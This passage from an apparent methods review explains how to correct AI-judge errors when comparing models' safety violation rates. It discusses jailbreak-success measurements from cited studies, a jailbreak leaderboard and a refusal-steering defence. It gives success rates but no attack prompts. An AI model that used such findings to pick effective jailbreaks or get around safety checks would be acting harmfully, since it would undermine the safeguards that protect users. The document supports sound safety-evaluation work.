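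Mozer recommends comparing residuals between arms as a diagnostic, which is sensible if the evaluator keeps the separate corrections whatever the comparison shows. Mozer also suggests applying the method where there should be no effect. For example, an evaluator could send both models thousands of harmless requests that neither is likely to answer with a violation. If the judge flags many more of B's responses, it is probably flagging B wrongly more often, at least for requests of that kind.

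### Judges that are equally accurate on both models

Mean residuals also depend on the violation rate, so they can differ between arms even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Suppose a third model, C, violates in 8.0% of its responses, and the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on C as on A. It flags 10.6% of C's responses, so the mean residual is −2.6 points for C and −3.8 for A. The flagged shares differ by 2.8 points, and a pooled correction leaves that difference unchanged, although the true difference is 4.0 points.

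As with the safeguard that halved model A's violations, each point of real difference appears as only 0.7 of a point. A judge that is equally accurate on both sides of a comparison shrinks a real difference but doesn't create one where none exists. Unequal accuracy is more dangerous, as model B shows, because it can create a false difference or reverse the ranking of two models.

Fiedler simulated comparisons in which the judge's accuracy was poor on one model and increasingly good on the other. The tuned estimator, with separate labels for each model, stayed comparatively stable. Correcting both models with the same sensitivity and specificity could give worse results than making no correction.

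### Replacing only the missing labels

Some analysts take a different shortcut. They keep the human labels where they have them and use the judge's scores for all the other responses. If people label a fraction f of the responses in each arm, the errors remain only in the unlabelled part, and the bias is

(1 − f)(δ_A − δ_B).

By Mozer's own formula, this bias is smaller than that of the pooled correction when people label the same fraction in each arm, although Mozer calls it "an even larger bias". With 10% of each model's responses labelled, it is 4.3 points for models A and B, compared with 4.8 for the pooled correction. It can be larger when the fractions differ. Labelling 30% of A's responses and 10% of B's would give a bias of 5.1 points. Those unequal fractions would also create a false difference of 0.8 points if the mean residual were −3.8 points for both models, whereas the pooled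 correction would then have no bias.

Arbour and colleagues tested a version of this shortcut on their two survey experiments. Their "digital twin" estimator uses an AI model to predict the choice each participant would have made under the other wording. About half the outcomes for each wording are therefore real and half are predicted, so the bias formula applies with f = 0.5. In the organ donation experiment, the difference in means was 4.4 percentage points, but the digital twin estimate was −27.8. In the green energy experiment, the figures were 24.7 and −19.6.

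The mean prediction errors under the two wordings must have differed by about 64 points in the first experiment and 89 in the second. Safety judges should do better, because judging a response that already exists is easier than predicting a person's choice from a profile. But the shortcut gave an effect with the wrong sign in both experiments, even though both were properly randomised.

### High accuracy can hide a large differential error

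*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) uses a simulation to show that an AI annotator's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it compares two groups. The simulation had 10,000 patient records, half from patients taking a new antibiotic, and three AI annotators that checked each record for an adverse reaction. One annotator reversed 15% of its verdicts at random. The other two were more accurate overall, but missed reactions much more often in one group than in the other.

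The error rates they chose imply the following flagged shares. The last column gives the drug's effect on the log-odds scale, as estimated by their logistic regressions. The true value was 1.0.

| Annotator | Accuracy | Flagged, old drug | Flagged, new drug | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 30% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Random errors | 85.0% | 36% | 50% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug, 1% to the old | 93.6% | 30% | 38% | 0.37 |
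| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug, 30% to the old | 93.8% | 21% | 49% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gave the estimate closest to the true effect on an absolute scale, although the last annotator's was almost as close. Its errors were equally common in both groups, so they shrank the difference between the groups. The two more accurate annotators had almost the same overall accuracy, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more dangerous. Their accuracy would give an evaluator no reason to prefer either.

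Yang and Wang then rescored essays from a real randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils in 30 American schools. With human graders, the estimated effect on social studies essays was 0.44. Eight AI models graded the same essays using the same rubric, and all found a benefit, but their estimates were smaller, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35. The estimate closest to the human one came from a model whose scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the human scores, not from the model with the highest correlation, 0.73.

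Random grading errors, as well as differential error, could explain these gaps. Researchers usually express effects like these in standard deviations of the score. Random errors increase the standard deviation without changing the average difference between the groups, so the effect looks smaller. Purely random errors would reduce an effect of 0.44 to about 0.32 at a correlation of 0.73, and to about 0.29 at a correlation of 0.65. Scores from the model with the lower correlation gave an effect of 0.35, so that model's errors were probably not purely random. Comparing the mean residuals of the treated and control essays would show how much of each gap came from differential error.

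### How judges' errors differ between AI models

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Pal tested twelve AI models with 400 harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside published jailbreak prompts. An AI judge decided whether each of a model's 800 replies complied, and one person checked about 80 of them. According to the judge, jailbreaks succeeded 70.8% of the time on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, and 12.6% of the time on the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. Agreement between the judge and the person (κ) was 0.71 for the small model and 0.91 for the large one. Across all twelve models, agreement tended to be lower when the success rate was higher (correlation −0.96).

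Because κ depends on how common successes are, it helps to convert these figures into numbers of disagreements. If the checked replies reflected the mix of plain and jailbreak prompts, the judge flagged about 41% of the small model's replies and 7% of the large model's. The small model's κ of 0.71 then means about 11 disagreements in 80 replies, and the large model's κ of 0.91 means about one.

The judge therefore seems to make far more mistakes on the small model, but κ does not show whether they are false flags or misses. The mean residual in the small model's checked replies would be −14 points if all 11 disagreements were false flags, and +14 if all were misses. Readers cannot correct the comparison if an evaluator publishes κ without the counts of each kind of error, so Pal recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model.

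Some replies were too confused to be a clear refusal or a clear answer, and the judge may have counted some of these as successes. Pal therefore also stress-tested the rankings by subtracting every confused reply from the success rates. Small models still averaged about 40% (excluding Phi-3.5-mini, which had done unusually well for a small model) and large ones about 16%, so the main finding held. Phi-3.5-mini's own rate fell from 25.4% to 16.2%, almost level with the 15.3% of Llama-3.1-70B, a far larger model. But its advantage over the other small models shrank, because their rates fell by even more percentage points. Its lead over Llama-3.2-3B, for example, fell from 28 points to 20.

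The same study compared success rates for identical prompts sent from five cities and found no detectable effect of location. Judge error is less of a worry in that comparison because the responses in every arm come from the same model. Unless location changes how the model writes, the judge should make about the same mistakes in each arm. There is no similar reason to expect matching mistakes when comparing two different models, or one model with and without a safeguard.

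### Differences between subjects and a puzzling claim of equal errors

The research organisation FAR.AI had people check 600 responses for its *AI Security Leaderboard*, which measures how easily users can jailbreak leading models. Its automated evaluator combined scores for compliance, relevance and harmful content from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. In the final results, the evaluator missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts. The miss rate ranged from 33% in biology to 11.4% in cybersecurity. Those subjects had 60 and 44 successful jailbreaks respectively, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The rate of wrong flags was 7.6% in chemistry and below 3% in every other subject.

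These differences could affect the leaderboard's main measure, which counts a jailbreak as universal in a subject if the evaluator records a success on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests. If the evaluator misses a third of successes in biology, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average and usually fall below the threshold. One that worked on every cybersecurity request would score about 89%. A random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four main models, but found some in cybersecurity for two of them.

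Better safeguards in biology may still be the main explanation. The evaluator's misses probably also vary between jailbreaks, because some produce more explicit answers than others. Ten expert-designed biology jailbreaks reached the threshold on an older model, Grok 4.3. That would be very unlikely if the evaluator missed a third of every jailbreak's successes.

The *AI Security Leaderboard* concludes that the evaluator's errors do not affect comparisons between models. The evaluator missed similar proportions of successes on Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%), but this is weaker evidence than it appears. These proportions depend on how many flagged responses are in the sample, and FAR.AI had chosen the two models' responses so that the evaluator had flagged about half. Separating the counts by verdict gives a different result.

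| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged responses people checked | 68 | 126 |
| Correct flags | 64 (94%) | 124 (98%) |
| Passed responses people checked | 104 | 102 |
| Successes among the passed responses | 21 (20%) | 37 (36%) |
| Share of the sample's successes that the evaluator missed | 24.7% | 23.0% |

Among responses the evaluator passed, successes were almost twice as common for Grok (36%) as for Gemini (20%). The shares of missed successes look alike only because the sample contained nearly twice as many flagged responses from Grok. The 36% and 20% are rough, since the sample also balanced subjects and types of request, and a proper estimate would weight for those too. Still, the gap between them is about two and a half standard errors.

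The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, the newer version in the main ranking, and 18 for Gemini. If the evaluator also misses more successes on Grok 4.5 than on Gemini, as it did with Grok 4.3, correcting for this would widen the gap. The reported order is therefore probably right, but the reason given for trusting it is weak.

The checks are less informative about the safest models. People found no successes in 100 responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so it wasn't possible to estimate how many successes the evaluator misses on those models. The first round of labelling had found five on GPT-5.5, all of which the evaluator missed, but blind reviewers later reclassified them as failures. The checks covered only one of the four models in the main ranking, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the other three were newer.

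Those gaps are unlikely to overturn the broadest result. The random search found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These two models could have a weakness like Grok's or Gemini's only if the evaluator missed a far larger share of successful jailbreaks on them than on the models people checked. Measuring smaller differences, such as whether one of the two is slightly safer, would require human labels for both.

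### When a judge errs mostly in one direction

*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies on the idea that a judge whose errors are mostly false flags is safe for testing a safeguard, because it would overstate the violation rate in both arms. The SARSteer defence is for AI models that accept speech. It changes a model's internal activations as it runs, so that the model refuses more harmful requests. By the judge's labels, attacks on Qwen2-Audio using one set of 250 spoken requests succeeded 51.6% of the time without the defence and 10.8% with it.

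People then checked 500 responses from five models, with and without the defence, without knowing which were which.

| | Judge passed | Judge flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People said safe | 271 | 43 |
| People said unsafe | 3 | 183 |

Lin and colleagues call their reported success rates upper bounds because false flags outnumber misses by 43 to 3. They infer from this that the safety improvement is, if anything, "under-estimated". Calling the rates upper bounds is reasonable for the average rate in the sample, but the inference about the improvement does not follow, because two rates can both be too high while their difference is too large, too small or exactly right.

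Ignoring the three misses, the true reduction is

flagged reduction − (false flags without the defence − false flags with it),

with false flags measured as a share of all responses in that arm. The improvement is understated only if false flags are more common with the defence. Lin and colleagues do not report how the 43 were divided between the two conditions.

Their description of the false flags gives some support to their inference. In all 43, the model clearly refused and then explained the danger or suggested a legal alternative, and the judge seems to have reacted to the topic. A defence that produces more refusals might well produce more of these false flags. But SARSteer pushes models towards a bare refusal, using the sentence "I cannot assist with that." If its refusals are shorter, with less explanation, the judge could make fewer false flags with the defence than without it.

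The direction of the error depends on what stays constant between the arms. If the judge wrongly flagged the same share of safe responses in both, the defended arm would contain more false flags because it contains more safe responses. The comparison would then understate the improvement, as the authors say. In the checked sample, however, the judge flagged 43 of 314 safe responses, or 13.7%. At that rate, it would flag 13.7% of responses from a model that never complied, which is more than the 10.8% it flagged for the defended Qwen2-Audio. Either the judge wrongly flags a smaller share of safe responses from the defended Qwen2-Audio, or the sample contained an unusually large share of flagged responses.

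Suppose instead that the judge's precision is the same in both arms. In the sample, 81% of flags were correct, and 1.1% of the passed responses were unsafe. Applied to both arms, these figures give true success rates of 42.3% without the defence and 9.7% with it. The reduction is then 32.6 points rather than the reported 40.8, so the judge would have overstated the improvement. Without separate counts for each arm, neither assumption is better supported than the other.

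For Qwen2-Audio, the defence almost certainly works under either assumption, because a reduction of 40.8 points is too large for plausible differences in false flags to explain. The smaller improvements are less certain. On Kimi-Audio, another speech model, the flagged rate fell from 15.6% to 10.0%. If 60% of the flags were correct without the defence and 90% with it, flagged true successes would make up 9.4% of responses without the defence and 9.0% with it, so nearly all the improvement would disappear. On a third model, Voxtral-Mini-3B, the flagged rate fell by only four points, from 34.0% to 30.0%.

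Lin and colleagues could settle much of this with the labels they already have. Hiding the defence condition from the labellers was good practice, but they can now add it back to the labelled data and count the errors in each arm. If they know how the sample was drawn, they can also weight those counts and correct each arm's success rate separately.

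## Correcting with the judge's sensitivity and specificity

Correcting each model separately requires new human labels for every model and version. An older method from medical screening could avoid this relabelling. The evaluator measures the judge's sensitivity and specificity once, then uses them to correct any model's flagged share. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

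### Inverting the flagged share

As before, the flagged share p depends on the true violation rate θ through

p = (1 − specificity) + θ · J,

where J is sensitivity + specificity − 1. Solving for θ gives the estimator:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J.

For model A, this is (0.078 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.70 = 4.0%. The numerator removes the wrong flags that even a perfectly behaved model would receive. The judge also shrinks real differences to 0.7 of their size, and dividing by J reverses this.

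In practice, the evaluator has to estimate both error rates from human labels. In the earlier sample of 1,000 responses, the judge flagged 33 of the 43 violations and passed 907 of the other 957 responses. That gives a sensitivity of 76.7%, a specificity of 94.8% and a corrected rate of 3.6%. The difference estimator gave 3.8% from the same labels.

Dividing by J also multiplies any error in the numerator by 1/J, and therefore its variance by 1/J². The variance roughly doubles when J is 0.70 and is 25 times as large when J is 0.20. At J = 0, the judge flags violating and non-violating responses equally often, so the share it flags provides no information about the violation rate.

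When the labelled responses are a separate sample from the N judged ones, Lee and colleagues give the variance as

[p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² · specificity(1 − specificity)/n₀ + θ² · sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/n₁] / J².

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of responses that people labelled non-violating and violating. With 10,000 judged responses, n₀ = 960 and n₁ = 40, the standard error for model A is 1.1 percentage points. About three quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity. A one-point error in specificity moves the estimate by 1.4 points, while a one-point error in sensitivity moves it by only 0.06 points, because so few responses are violations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, which describes Pinterest's system, gives a more extreme case. If 0.1% of content violates a policy and the judge wrongly flags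 0.1% of the rest, about half of all flags are wrong.

The estimate can also be negative. If the judge flagged 4% of a model's responses and had a specificity of 95%, the estimated violation rate would be −1.4%. Lee and colleagues replace negative estimates with zero.

If a judge flags nothing, no value for its sensitivity can turn that into an estimate of how many defects it missed. This happened in one test in *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied a judge of AI agents that handle transactions. For a judge that catches about a fifth of defects and flags 10% of cases, the paper calculates a true rate of 29% to 56%, depending on the error rates assumed. It also concludes that any nonzero rate from such an insensitive judge must be a large undercount, whatever the specificity. This is too strong, because false positives can push the flagged rate above the true rate. With a sensitivity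 of 20%, a specificity of 95% and a true rate of 2%, the judge would flag 5.3% of cases.

### Precision when people label a random sample

If people label a random sample of the responses being evaluated, the Rogan–Gladen estimator needs no extra assumption, because the sample estimates the judge's error rates on those same responses. But the estimator uses the labels inefficiently. Fiedler shows in an appendix that it equals the tuned estimator with the weight λ set to 1/J.

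The Rogan–Gladen weight, 1/J, is too large for every imperfect judge that does better than chance. The best weight is at most the violation rate among flagged responses minus the rate among passed ones, so it can't exceed 1, while 1/J can't be less than 1. For model A, 1/J is 1.43 and the best weight is 0.37. With 1,000 labels from model A's fixed set of 10,000 responses, the Rogan–Gladen weight gives a standard error of 0.99 points, compared with 0.59 from the human labels alone and 0.51 with the best weight.

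Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, unless the judge is perfect, the tuned estimator is the most precise in large samples, followed by the unscaled difference estimator and then Rogan–Gladen. For a yes-or-no judge, no other standard large-sample method is more precise than the tuned estimator without further assumptions.

The variance formulas simplify when the judge has scored far more responses than people have labelled. If ρ is the correlation between judge scores and human labels, the design effect (the estimator's variance divided by the variance from using human labels alone) is 1 − ρ² for the tuned estimator and 1/ρ² − 1 for Rogan–Gladen.

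| Correlation ρ | Tuned estimator | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 10.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 1.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Rogan–Gladen therefore improves on human labels alone only if the correlation ρ is above about 0.71. Model A's judge has a correlation of 0.51, and would need a specificity of about 98.6% to reach the threshold with the same sensitivity. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI responses, and none reached the threshold. One of them, GPT-4.1-mini, did reach it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

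Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models and two judges, and revealed people's votes for only 10% of the comparisons. J was between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with the tuned estimator and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but they were of little use because they covered most of the range from 0% to 100%. In simulations where sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

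Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit by converting the limit to the judge's scale instead of dividing by J. For model A's judge, a limit of 5% becomes 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.05, or 8.5%. The test then subtracts a margin for uncertainty, which with 1,000 labels lowers the limit to about 7.2% at the 5% significance level. Model A's flagged share is 7.8%, so it would fail the test even though its true rate is 4.0%. The conversion keeps the arithmetic stable but cannot remove the uncertainty about the judge. Feng and colleagues accept that versions of PPI have more statistical power, but prefer their method because it shows what kinds of mistakes the judge makes.

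They also found that their test would be much more powerful if the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly. For a population like model A's, knowing these rates and having 10,000 judged responses would give a standard error of 0.38 points, the same precision as about 2,600 human labels. This makes it tempting to measure the error rates thoroughly once and reuse them.

### The case for reusing error rates

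Suppose people labelled model A's responses last month, and the evaluator now has the retrained version of A and model C, but no labels for either. The retrained version violates the rule in 1.0% of responses, and model C does so in 8.0%. The judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on all three models. The table shows what each method would estimate in large samples using only A's labels.

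| Method | Retrained A (true rate 1.0%) | Model C (true rate 8.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share, uncorrected | 5.7% | 10.6% |
| Difference estimator | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| A's violation rates among flagged and passed responses | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.0% | 8.0% |

Corrections based on A's mean residual, or on A's violation rates among flagged and passed responses, fail here because those figures change with how common violations are. The difference estimator's error is (1 − J) times the labelled data's violation rate minus the new data's. For model C, that is 0.30 × (4.0 − 8.0), or −1.2 points. Rogan–Gladen takes only the judge's sensitivity and specificity from A's data, so it estimates both models' violation rates correctly.

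Lee and colleagues base their case for the estimator on this property. They assume that the judge's verdict depends only on whether the response is truly positive or negative, and argue that this is reasonable when the same judge and prompt score both datasets. Labelled data often have a different violation rate from test data, because researchers collect them in advance to study the judge's mistakes and may include extra violations on purpose. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues fixed the judge's error rates and set the true violation rate in the test data to 50%, then varied the rate in the labelled data from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimator stayed unbiased across this range. With the judge from their main simulation (J = 0.60), the difference estimator would be off by 10 percentage points when the labelled rate is 25% or 75%.

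### Why the error rates may not transfer

The simulation assumes that the judge is equally accurate on the labelled sample and on another model's responses, which is the assumption an evaluator would most need to check. Random labelling makes a sample representative of the set it came from, but it does not ensure that the judge's accuracy carries over to another model. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or prompt type could change the judge's error rates, and the previous section gave evidence that safety judges err more on some models than on others.

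Model B, on which the judge's specificity is 90% instead of 95%, shows how badly reuse can go. Its true rate is 4.0%, like model A's, and its flagged share is 12.6%. Using A's error rates gives

(0.126 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.70 = 10.9%.

The estimate for A is still 4.0%, so the false gap between the models grows from 4.8 points to 6.9. Using A's mean residual in the difference estimator for B would give 8.8%, which is also too high but closer to the correct rate. With B's own specificity, Rogan–Gladen gives the correct rate, (0.126 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.65 = 4.0%.

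The gap grows because the specificity cancels when both models share the same error rates, which leaves

estimated difference = (p_B − p_A) / J.

If the judge is better than chance, the shared correction enlarges the difference in flagged shares but cannot change which model looks safer, so it cannot repair a ranking that the judge got wrong. With 10,000 judged responses per model and 1,000 labels from A, Fiedler's variance formula gives a 95% interval of about 5.1 to 8.6 points for the false gap. More labels from A would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

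A small change in the judge's specificity can change which estimator is more accurate. For model C, the borrowed Rogan–Gladen correction was exactly right and the difference estimator was 1.2 points too low. If the judge's specificity on C had been 94.4% instead of 95%, Rogan–Gladen would have been the less accurate of the two. A conventional test with 80% power would need about 15,000 labelled non-violating responses to detect a half-point drop in specificity, even if the evaluator knew the old specificity exactly. Estimating C's violation rate directly would take far fewer labels.

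Sensitivity can also change when one model improves. Suppose two thirds of model A's violations are blatant, and the judge catches 90% of those but only 45% of the subtle ones. Its overall sensitivity is 75%. Safety training then halves the violation rate to 2.0% by removing only blatant violations, so two thirds of the remaining ones are subtle. Sensitivity falls to 60%, and correcting with the old error rates gives an estimate of 1.6%. This exaggerates the improvement, even though the judge still catches each kind of violation at the same rate as before.

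Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, then combining the corrected rates. This would solve the problem if the evaluator could tell which group each response belongs to, but unlabelled responses can't easily be sorted into blatant and subtle violations.

Researchers sometimes have to assume that a judge's error rates transfer to data on which they weren't measured. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used Rogan–Gladen to estimate how often two reviews of a scientific paper make similar points. Its judge had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97% on 164 labelled pairs, none of which compared two human reviewers. The paper assumed the same error rates for human pairs, calling this "a plausible but untested assumption". Its intervals allow for sampling error in the two rates, but not for the possibility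 that the rates differ for human pairs.

### A comparison that pointed the wrong way

In Fiedler's simulations, the true difference between the two models was 5 points. Intervals from the shared correction contained it less often than they should, even when J was moderate for both models and differed by only 0.05 between them, and this shortfall grew as J fell. The earlier finding that a shared correction can be worse than none came from simulations in which J was 0.30 for one model and as high as 0.60 for the other.

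Fiedler then compared the accuracy, rather than the safety, of two small AI models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions. The judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. A random third of the questions supplied the labels, and the rest formed the test set. On the biology test questions, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, a difference of 4.8 points. The table gives the estimated differences in points, with 95% intervals.

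| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen with separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| Tuned estimator with separate labels | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | 13.3 (8.2 to 18.5) |

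Both judges ranked the models the wrong way round, and applying Qwen's error rates to both models made the mistake two or three times as large. The stretching formula accounts for this almost exactly. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen, and dividing its raw difference of −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33. Its J on Gemma was only 0.09, mainly because it recognised 75% of Gemma's correct answers but 99% of Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but dividing by 0.09 made the interval too wide to be useful.

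The tuned estimator got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead. The random draw of questions is probably a better explanation than Fiedler's, which is that no method is reliable with such a poor judge. The published error rates imply that Gemma was right on 193 of the 239 labelled questions and Qwen on 163, a lead of about 13 points. With J so low, the tuned estimator relies mostly on the human labels, so it reproduced that lead. Both judges' results used the same labelled questions, so they are not independent evidence.

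Checking whether J differs between the models gave a clear warning in biology but was less helpful in mathematics. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference in J included zero with both judges. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind, with both intervals excluding zero, when the true difference was only 0.3 points. Fiedler therefore treats a small difference in J as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates.

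The formula is not specific to exam questions, so a shared correction would exaggerate a false safety difference in the same way. Safety judges may do better than the judges in this test, which is hard because it uses small models and judges that cannot see the final answer.

### Assuming only bounds on the judge's errors

An evaluator who doubts that the error rates transfer exactly may still be willing to set limits on them. Suppose the judge's sensitivity on model A is between 65% and 85% and its specificity is between 94% and 96%. Putting the extremes into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a violation rate between 2.3% and 6.2%. For model B, the same limits give 8.4% to 14.1%, which excludes the true rate of 4.0% because the judge's specificity on B is only 90%, below the assumed minimum. Lowering the minimum specificity to 88% gives 0.8% to 14.1%, which includes the true rate but is too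 wide to be much help.

In *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) combine such limits with human labels from the model under test. They choose the violation rate, sensitivity and specificity that make the human labels and judge scores most probable, while keeping the error rates within the limits. Without limits, this method is as precise as the tuned estimator in large samples. Correct limits can make it more precise because they add information that the labels alone do not provide. In their simulations, the gains were largest with few labels or a poor judge.

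They also tested incorrect limits, using 50 labelled and 10,000 judged responses. When the limits were far from the judge's true error rates, narrow limits could make the method no better than the tuned estimator, or worse. Wider limits were more robust but gave a smaller gain in precision.

Incorrect limits on the judge's sensitivity and specificity can outweigh even a large number of human labels. Suppose people label 1,000 of model B's responses and the judge alone scores another 9,000. The evaluator fixes sensitivity at 75% and specificity at 95%, the values measured on model A. The human labels alone give a violation rate of 4.0%, but with the error rates fixed, the most probable value in large samples with these proportions is 9.4%. The judge flags 12.6% of responses, and because the method cannot lower the specificity to account for this, it raises the violation rate instead. Shen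 and colleagues prove that this kind of bias remains however much data the evaluator collects, and that errors in the false-positive rate matter most when failures are rare.

In further tests, they calculated the limits from the same human labels that they used for estimation. On data about unsafe responses, this reduced the mean squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods. A modest gain makes sense because limits calculated this way add no new information about the judge. They note that their theory does not cover this double use of the labels.

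Limits on the judge's error can also be applied directly to the final comparison. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) tested whether three differences between experimental conditions would keep their direction if an AI rater's estimate for each condition were wrong by up to 5 points either way. The observed differences were 2.3, 7.0 and −16.7 points. Errors of 5 points in opposite directions can shift a difference by 10, so only the third was sure to keep its direction. The paper also applied the Rogan–Gladen correction separately to each condition in the second comparison, and the resulting interval for the difference included zero.

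### Choosing a correction

The tuned estimator is the better choice when people can label a random sample of each model's responses. Post-stratification by the judge's verdict works equally well for a yes-or-no judge. Both use the labels more efficiently than Rogan–Gladen, and neither requires the judge to behave the same way on different models.

Pinterest has such labels but plans to use them for the Rogan–Gladen correction. It normally reports the judge's uncorrected rate, and applies the correction when the estimated false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured violation rate. Its engineers rightly re-estimate the judge's error rates on samples drawn in the same way as the main sample, because convenience samples can give inaccurate estimates. But they could use the labels from these matched samples to correct the violation rate directly, which would usually be more precise.

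Rogan–Gladen is most useful when new labels are unavailable and the violation rate has probably changed more than the judge's error rates. For example, a company might monitor one unchanged model while the share of dangerous requests rises and falls. If the dangerous requests and the harmless ones each stay similar, as do the model's responses to them, old error rates should give a better estimate than an old mean residual. This similarity is much harder to assume after retraining, after adding a safeguard or when comparing different models, because the responses may then be harder or easier to judge.

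If an evaluator must compare models without labels for each one, assuming a range for the judge's error rates is safer than applying a single correction estimated elsewhere. The range should allow specificity to differ between the models, because a difference of a few percentage points can create a false gap larger than the violation rates themselves.

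## Precision and intervals when labels are few or violations rare

If people label a random sample of each model's responses, the corrected violation rate is right on average. It isn't necessarily more precise than the rate among the labelled responses, though, and a 95% interval around it may not contain the true rate 95% of the time. Evaluators have to check precision and coverage separately.

Model A's judge shows how a valid correction can still do harm. Suppose people label 1,000 random responses, and the judge scores so many others that its flagged share is effectively exact. (The earlier standard errors were slightly smaller because they applied to a fixed set of 10,000, of which people had read a tenth.)

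| Weight on the judge, λ | Standard error (points) | Human labels needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (human labels alone) | 0.62 | 1,000 |
| 1 (unscaled difference estimator) | 0.75 | about 680 |
| 0.374 (best weight) | 0.53 | about 1,350 |

All three estimates are unbiased, but using the judge's scores without reweighting them loses as much precision as discarding 320 labels. Giving the scores the right weight adds as much precision as about 350 more labels would.

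### Where the best weight comes from

Write Y for the human label and f for the judge's score. With n labels, the variance of the tuned estimator is

[Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, f) + λ² Var(f)] / n.

The derivative with respect to λ is zero when

λ = Cov(Y, f) / Var(f).

This weight, λ, is the slope from regressing human labels on judge scores. In *Regression for the Mean*, Eyre and Madras (2024) recommend thinking of λ as this slope rather than as a level of trust in the judge, from 0 (ignore it) to 1 (trust it fully). With this weight, the design effect is again 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between labels and scores.

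For a yes-or-no judge, Chen and colleagues write the covariance as θ × (sensitivity − p). For model A that is 0.04 × (0.75 − 0.078), or 0.0269. Dividing this by the variance of the scores, which is 0.078 × 0.922, or 0.0719, gives a slope λ of 0.374. Because λ is below one half, the unscaled correction makes the estimate less precise here. Gronsbell and colleagues extend this condition to regression coefficients and other quantities.

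The best weight changes when the judge's average also comes from a limited sample. If the judge scores N unlabelled responses, the uncertainty in their average adds λ² Var(f)/N to the variance, and the best weight becomes

λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) Var(f)].

With 1,000 labelled responses, the best weight λ falls to 0.336 if there are 9,000 unlabelled responses and to 0.187 if there are only 1,000. If the formula averages the judge's scores over all responses, including the labelled ones, the best λ stays at 0.374 regardless of the number of unlabelled responses.

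A smaller pool also reduces the precision gained from using the judge. If people label n of the M responses in the pool, the estimate is as precise as one from n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/M)] labels without a judge. For model A's population, 1,000 labels with the judge are equivalent to about 1,310 without it when M is 10,000, and about 1,150 when M is 2,000.

### How many labels a judge can save

With a large pool, the tuned estimator needs a fraction ρ² fewer human labels than an estimate from human labels alone for the same precision. Model A's judge has a ρ² of 0.26, so the estimator needs about a quarter fewer. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that no unbiased estimator can reduce the number of labels further when labels are chosen at random and verdicts are yes-or-no, unless it also uses information about the prompts.

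Their main result limits ρ² itself. Let b be the model's true score, which in a safety test is the share of its responses that are safe, and let the agreement rate be the share of responses on which the judge matches people. If

0.5 ≤ agreement rate ≤ b,

then ρ² is at most 0.5. The judge can therefore save at most half the labels, however many responses it scores.

Model A meets this condition, because its judge agrees with people on 94.2% of responses and 96% of the responses are safe. In safety testing, the condition holds when at least half the judge's flags are wrong. Agreement is no higher than the safe share when the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are violations. Missed violations count towards both totals, so this happens when there are at least as many wrong flags as correct ones.

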